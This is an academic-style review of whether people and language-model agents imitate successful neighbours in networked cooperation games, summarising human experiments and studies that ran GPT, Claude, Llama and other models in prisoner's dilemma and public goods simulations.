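Cimini and Sánchez argue that rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs produce no network effect because nothing in such rules depends on who is linked to whom. Reinforcement learners consider only their own choices and earnings. An agent that calculates its best reply in a prisoner's dilemma defects, because defecting pays more whatever the others do. An agent that copies others without regard to payoff spreads cooperation and defection equally well. When agents copy high earners, by contrast, cooperators can form clusters, and how far these spread depends on the network. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, reaches a similar result using models built on the behaviour observed in experiments. The outcome in these models is the same in a well-mixed population as on very different networks.

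However, ignoring neighbours' payoffs does not guarantee that the network has no effect. In Cimini and Sánchez's own simulations, agents who ignored those payoffs but aspired to less than the payoff for mutual defection, so that two defectors were both satisfied, sustained cooperation only on fixed networks. Cimini and Sánchez consider such low aspirations questionable. The level of cooperation also depended on the aspiration, at around 50% when agents aspired to more than the payoff for mutual cooperation and around 20% when aspirations adapted to experience.

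The case against copying also depends on what agents copy. Cimini and Sánchez's copying agents adopt one another's probabilities and never try new ones, so the variety of rules can only shrink. In Grujić and colleagues' simulations, agents copied single moves, and copying the best neighbour combined with random choices reproduced both the level of cooperation and the lack of a network effect. That combination probably fails for a different reason. The neighbour with the highest payoff is nearly always a defector, so these agents would choose almost independently of their own last move, whereas people's last moves predict their next ones well.

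The test also assumes that networks never affect human cooperation, but in the experiments of Rand and colleagues, cooperation was higher on fixed rings than on reshuffled ones when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. Reinforcement learning of this kind would predict no difference between the two. Cimini and Sánchez's advice to stop using payoff-comparison rules for human behaviour therefore goes further than the evidence.

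### Where people do copy

Market experiments provide better evidence of copying. In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Grujić and Lenaerts describe an experiment by Jose Apesteguia and others in which players imitated when they could see how successful their competitors were, and did so more when the gap in profits was larger. Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2018), in *Learning in network games*, also note that imitation explains behaviour well in such games.

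A Cournot game is also a social dilemma, in which the firms together earn most if they all hold back production. But whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most. Copying the most successful firm therefore raises production until the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. Firms that work out their own best reply stop raising production earlier and keep some profit. Copying the most successful firm is therefore worse for cooperation in this game than selfish calculation, for the same reason that copying the most successful player removes cooperators from a well-mixed population.

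The lattice experiment with hidden earnings supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In one of Grujić and Lenaerts' models, players who saw their neighbours' earnings cooperated about 33% of the time halfway through the game, compared with about 40% for those who did not. Seeing earnings made cooperators more likely to copy a richer defector and defectors more likely to keep defecting. Defectors earn more in an ordinary neighbourhood, so showing players their neighbours' earnings mostly makes defection look more successful.

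People also take cues from others without looking at payoffs. In public goods games, many people contribute more when others do, and the conditional cooperators in the network experiments behave similarly. Among the German students, cooperation was most common when all four neighbours had cooperated, even though defecting paid most in that situation. Traulsen and colleagues take this as a sign that people follow what is common as well as what is successful. But even with four cooperating neighbours, fewer than half of the players cooperated, so they were not simply copying the majority. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* treats others' behaviour as information about the social norm, and reproduces features of the large Aragón experiment by combining self-interest with a tendency to follow that norm.

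Whether such responses count as copying depends partly on the definition of copying. A player who cooperates because the neighbours did may be conforming, reciprocating, or expecting them to cooperate again. In the models, payoff-blind copying covers only conformity.

Kovářík and colleagues tried to separate these motives by recording which information players looked up before choosing. Groups of eight played on fixed networks for 20 rounds, and in some versions players had to request any information about their neighbours' actions and payoffs. A player who never looked at others' payoffs could not have been copying successful neighbours. When the researchers estimated learning rules from choices alone, they attributed rules to people who had not looked up the information those rules require. When they also used the requests, most behaviour fitted reinforcement learning or a best reply to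 the neighbours' last choices, and they found almost no imitation. Players with several neighbours tended towards reinforcement learning, the simpler rule.

The researchers expect the bias to be worse in games with two strategies, such as the prisoner's dilemma, because more rules then predict the same choice. This casts doubt on estimates of copying based on choices alone, whether they find much copying or little. But the near-absence of imitation may not carry over to other games, because their main game had four strategies and rewarded neighbours for choosing different ones, so copying a neighbour would usually have earned a low payoff. They did find broadly the same rules in a second game that rewarded coordination.

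### Short games among strangers

These experiments lasted 20 to 60 rounds per condition, and people were still changing how they played. The German students' unexplained choices had more than halved by the end. In the 2010 experiment, the number of players who always defected rose from 15 in the first part to 33 in the last, and the number who always cooperated rose from one to six. Mason, Suri and Watts, in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, note that experiments on cooperation usually last a few hours at most, while people outside the laboratory may have years of experience. In 571 experiments run over two years, they found that behaviour in a public goods game changed as players gained experience. An imitation share measured in the first 25 rounds may therefore describe how people explore an unfamiliar game rather than how they behave once they know it.

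Players in these experiments also have to choose in every round. A player who repeats a choice may have reconsidered it, or may not have thought about it at all. The imitation share therefore cannot be separated from the revision rate in these data, and the two have very different effects in the models.

The players were also anonymous to one another, which removed most of the usual reasons to copy a particular person, such as friendship or a good reputation. The screens showed exact earnings, which people seldom know about friends or colleagues. The experiments may therefore understate how much people copy those they trust and overstate how much they copy those who earn more.

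## Tests with artificial agents

In experiments with people, researchers have to infer from a player's choices whether the player copied anyone. Artificial agents make this easier, because researchers decide what each agent sees and can rerun the same agent with one piece of information removed. Most recent tests use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers describe the game in words, report the result of each round and ask the model for its next move.

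In this section, "probability of imitation" has two meanings. Where agents choose their own moves, it is the imitation share, or how often an agent copies a neighbour's move. In other studies, a program does the copying. It compares the agents' earnings and replaces poor agents with copies of richer ones, often by the logistic formula, and the experimenter sets the probability.

### Language models on a ring in 2024

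In an early test, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) replaced the people in the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with language models. In the original experiments, cooperation held up on fixed networks if b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. The new study, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers adapted the human players' instructions and asked the models to pretend to be human. Groups of 8 agents played long games and groups of 25 played 15 rounds, with five runs per condition. After each round, agents saw their neighbours' choices and points, so they had the information to copy the highest earner.

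The fixed network did not stabilise cooperation among the agents as it had among people. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time at every combination of b/c and k. Its agents fell into a two-round cycle that no human group had shown, and they largely ignored their neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated more when the program reshuffled its neighbours every round than when they stayed the same, the reverse of what people did.

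GPT-4 responded to its surroundings in other ways. On the fixed rings, it tended to cooperate when b/c was at least k. In a separate test, an agent had four cooperating neighbours for five rounds, after which defectors gradually replaced them. GPT-4 and a Claude model from Anthropic cooperated at high rates at first and almost stopped once three of the four neighbours defected. Han and colleagues' conclusion that language models barely adjust to others therefore fits GPT-3.5 much better than GPT-4. But the test does not show that GPT-4 copied its neighbours, because retaliation would have looked the same.

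These results describe models that several generations have since replaced.

### Nine models in the place of Spanish pupils

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the Aragón experiment with nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The networks, payoffs and sequence of reshuffled neighbours were the same as those the pupils had faced. The researchers presented the two choices as colours so that the models would not recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They also told the models in the prompt that their neighbours were human, which changed the models' behaviour substantially.

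The nine models cooperated at very different levels on the square lattice. Qwen3 cooperated most, and versions of Llama with altered alignment training behaved differently from the originals. The researchers used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the pupils' average. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as the pupils' had, and was similar on both networks. Some of this agreement on the lattice comes from choosing the closest of nine models.

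The agreement was weaker for individuals. This table gives the average share of rounds in which an agent cooperated and, in brackets, the standard deviation between agents:

| Condition | Pupils | Llama 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| 2 to 16 neighbours, fixed | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Square lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
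| 2 to 16 neighbours, new each round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

On the fixed lattice, the Llama agents' cooperation rates varied about as much as chance alone would produce. If every agent had cooperated at random 29.1% of the time for 51 rounds, the standard deviation would have been 0.064. The same calculation for the pupils gives 0.068, well below the 0.170 observed, so some pupils really were more cooperative than others. These figures suggest that chance does not largely explain the pupils' variation on the lattice, although Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues concluded from a similar chance model that it could. On the network with hubs, the Llama agents varied almost as much as the pupils. They were all copies of one model, so this variation must have come from their positions and experiences.

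The models also responded to their neighbours differently from the pupils. After cooperating, pupils were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Llama 4 showed a similar tendency, but on the lattice its rates of cooperating again differed from the pupils' by 39 percentage points on average. After Llama 4 defected, its cooperation rate changed with the number of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from the pupils'. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, the gap after cooperating fell to 25 points.

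Agents in this study saw their neighbours' earnings, but the analysis relates their choices only to how many neighbours cooperated. It therefore shows that Llama 4 reacts to its neighbours, but not whether it copies successful ones. Keeping neighbours fixed raised cooperation by five points on the lattice and lowered it by five on the other network.

### Differences between models, networks and prompts

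In Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, eight agents played 16 rounds on three types of network. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could drop a neighbour or add a new one. They knew their own budget and their neighbours' last moves but not what the neighbours earned, so they could not copy the most successful one. In the mixed population, two agents ran each of four open-weight models:

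| Model | Small-world network | Network with hubs | Random network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Neighbours per agent at the start | 6.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on random networks to their random structure. The last row suggests a simpler reason. With only eight agents, the small-world network linked nearly every pair. Cooperating there cost about 31 cents per round out of a starting budget of one dollar, compared with about 12 cents on the random network. Agents who could not pay had to defect. Either the number of neighbours or the budget rule could have produced the whole difference in cooperation.

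The wording of the prompt affected cooperation about as much as the network did. Agents cooperated 65% of the time under a neutral prompt, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. It would be strange for agents that simply followed payoffs to cooperate more when told to be selfish.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, different personalities from the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. Agents described as "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time in two-player games, compared with 22% for "thinking" types. On a network, agents chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. After 20 rounds, both sides had cooperated on 48% of links in a regular network, 46% in a slightly rewired small-world network and 37% in a heavily rewired one.

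The measurements in Qiu's study contradict its explanation that long-distance links let defection get past the tightly knit clusters of a regular lattice. The regular network was less clustered than the slightly rewired one, with a 9% chance that two neighbours of an agent were also neighbours of each other, compared with 34%. The average distance between its agents was also shorter (3.0 steps against 3.6). Unlike the other networks, it gave every agent exactly four neighbours.

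Two of Qiu's other tests are more relevant to copying. Cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when agents no longer learned how many of their neighbours had cooperated, but it hardly changed when they lost the record of their past games with each partner. So these agents responded more to the behaviour of their neighbours overall than to how a particular partner had treated them. They did not copy successful neighbours, because the prompt did not include neighbours' earnings.

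Qiu also found that, in a network with hubs, both sides cooperated on 67.5% of links when the five best-connected agents had a cooperative personality and on 28% when they had a competitive one. Part of this difference is direct, since a hub that defects prevents mutual cooperation on all its links. Overall cooperation was lower with Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3, but rewiring still reduced it.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), groups of four agents played a coordination game on a network that determined who received whose messages. When the agents were told they were arranged in a ring, Llama agents cooperated 67% of the time and Qwen agents 59%, but Mixtral agents only 7% and DeepSeek agents 8%. When they were not told about the ring, all of them cooperated, even though each still saw messages from only two of the other three. The missing messages therefore cannot explain the drop in cooperation.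 Telling a language model about a network may affect it differently from only limiting the messages it sees.

### Learners that copy nobody

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) removed copying in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. Each of their 32 agents trains its own neural network by trial and error, using only its own payoffs. This is a more powerful form of the Q-learning described earlier, which used a small table instead of a neural network. An agent meets a random neighbour, sees that neighbour's last move and plays a donation game in which b is five times c. They ran 100 networks of each of three types for 100,000 rounds.

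Cooperation did better on sparse networks and on those with long average distances between agents. Most runs on random networks ended in complete mutual defection when the network had more than a fifth of all possible links (about six neighbours per agent). In small-world networks with four neighbours per agent on average, mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average distance was above 3.5 steps and rose above 90% when the distance was below three.

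Son and colleagues explain the effect of the number of neighbours by considering opponents who retaliate, cooperating only with agents whose last move was cooperative. Against such an opponent, an agent does best by always cooperating if it gives the next game more than c/b, or 20%, of the weight it gives the current one. These agents gave it 99%. But an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of opponent several times in a row, which Son and colleagues compare to caring less about the future. They explain the effect of distance by how quickly defection spreads. When one agent starts to defect, its neighbours learn to respond by defecting, and on a network with short paths defection soon reaches every agent.

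The results only partly fit the simple rule that b/c must exceed k for cooperators to be favoured. With b/c at 5, the collapse of cooperation at around six neighbours seems to fit the rule, but defection also took over on networks with four neighbours per agent, where the rule predicts that cooperators would be favoured. The study tested only one value of b/c, so it cannot show whether the limit on neighbours rises with the benefit, as it does under the death-birth rule.

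In a further test, every agent could choose its partner from the whole population. If agents saw only the candidates' last move, mutual cooperation spread quickly. If they could also recognise individuals, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, because a defector had to learn to exploit only one victim, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate against everyone who exploited it. Showing these agents the candidates' last five or ten moves brought mutual cooperation back above 50%. But when agents could not recognise individuals, longer records slowed the spread of cooperation, because they helped defectors tell agents who always cooperate from those who retaliate.

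### Do language models copy their neighbours?

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) measured copying in a search task where participants on a network guessed positions in a space and could see their neighbours' guesses. Humans copied 54% of the time, the standard language-model agents 77%, and a variant of those agents 86%. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but this link was weaker among the standard language-model agents than in any other group.

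The study interprets this as nearly payoff-blind copying of positions. The correlation does not test this directly, because it compares agents who copy often with agents who copy rarely, rather than comparing the neighbours each agent could have copied. The language models also tended to make the same first guess, near the centre, so some of the apparent copying may be similar agents choosing the same positions independently. The shuffling test used on human players could distinguish this from actual copying.

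Models of copying may not predict what a language model will do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calculated that larger payoffs strengthen defectors in a finite population of copiers, since raising payoffs has the same effect as lowering K. But when five language models played at ten payoff scales, the share of them that behaved like permanent defectors fell as payoffs rose. The paper notes that the calculation covers strategies competing for survival, whereas the language models could not be replaced, so the difference is not evidence against the formula as a description of copying.

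*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses two kinds of agents. The rule-based agents copy the strategies of higher earners, while the language-model agents learn from the outcomes they observe and vote on a common norm.

### Passing on the strategies of successful agents

Experimenters usually have to arrange for successful strategies to spread among language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents running the same model played a game in random pairs that never met twice. A donor decided how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new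 agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own modified versions of those strategies. This continued for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes used a well-mixed population, where copying the richest would normally remove generous agents. But donors could refuse to help agents with a record of giving little. Over five runs per model, average earnings rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that success requires a threshold level of initial generosity, but five runs are little evidence for one.

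Claude's earnings rose when donors were given the option to spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Gemini used this option in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer, while Claude used it in fewer than one in a thousand.

It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New agents did not copy survivors exactly. Claude's were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous, so Claude's cooperation could have risen even if survival had been random. Survivors became more generous relative to the eliminated agents in six generations of Claude's best run, but in only two of GPT-4o's. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem with a neutral condition that has no selection, where any change must come from how agents rewrite strategies. Its agents also cannot plan for survival,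 because they do not know the rules of the market.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents multiply in proportion to their success and replace others. Outcomes depended mainly on which company made the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced populations dominated by aggressive agents in up to 77% of runs that began with a biased population. GPT-5.4 Mini reached cooperative outcomes in 70% of runs under one type of prompt.

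The same GPT model did much worse for cooperation in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and had a "selfish" or "collective" instruction. The models had written their strategies in advance as computer programs. Users met in random groups and played one of three games for 20 rounds. Each user then compared earnings with one random other user and copied that user's model and instruction by the logistic formula, drawing a new program to match. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

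| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Group earnings (0 = worst possible, 100 = best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15 |

In groups of 64, selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini alone made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective agents and do so well that others copy them, but such groups are rarer when groups are larger. Group size also affects the return on contributing in the public goods game. The pot always doubles, so a contributor gets back half of what it put in when the group has four members,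 but only about 3% when it has 64.

Copying depended only weakly on earnings in this study. Earnings ranged from 0 to 1 and K was 1, so even the largest possible gap in earnings gave a 73% chance of copying, and a gap of 0.1 gave 52%. Selfish instructions still spread because a small bias adds up over 512 users and 2,000 generations. The results were sensitive to K, but larger groups remained riskier. The users had no fixed neighbours, so the study does not show whether a network would have protected collective users.

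### Whom the copier compares itself with

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that population size can reverse which model spreads. The models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units (an equal share is 20 per player), everyone loses their savings with probability p.

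These models' contributions depended little on the stakes or on their partners. Four of the five contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero and giving could not help them. Several correctly identified which strategy earned more but did not change their contributions. No model consistently chose the most profitable response to partners with fixed behaviour.

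Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread by logistic copying with K = 1. In a population of six, all sitting at one table, copying favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30, seated at random tables, it favoured a model that gave exactly the equal share when risk was moderate or high.

For example, suppose the risk is 90%, five players give 20 each and one gives 18. The pool misses its target by 2, so on average the five keep 2 units each and the sixth keeps 2.2. The low contributor caused the failure but earned more than anyone it can be compared with. In a population of 30 with one such player, it still earns 2.2 on average, because every group it joins fails. But the other 29 are grouped with it only 17% of the time and earn about 16.9, so at K = 1 it would almost certainly copy one of them.

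In the weak-selection results, cooperators could not win if agents compared themselves only with a direct neighbour. The same principle applies to groups of artificial agents whose operators keep whichever model earned most. If operators compare agents within one team, they reward the agent that contributed least, but comparing results across many teams can reward agents that make their teams succeed.

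### Tests of the strongest models

Most large experiments use small or cheap models because they need many model calls. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) included nine leading models from three companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each played scripted opponents in 38 games, only once per combination, because these models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial. Cooperation differed between companies and between generations of models from the same company, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. The scripted opponents did not copy other players, and the games were not played on a network.

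*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Argon 4. Each agent predicted the values of its own mathematical functions and was scored only on its own accuracy. Some groups also had a message board, which the prompt mentioned but did not ask agents to use. Agents used it anyway, so strong models do share information, and may learn from one another, without being told to. But posting a message did not lower an agent's score, whereas cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff. No one has yet tested whether models this capable would copy a neighbour who had earned high payoffs by defecting.
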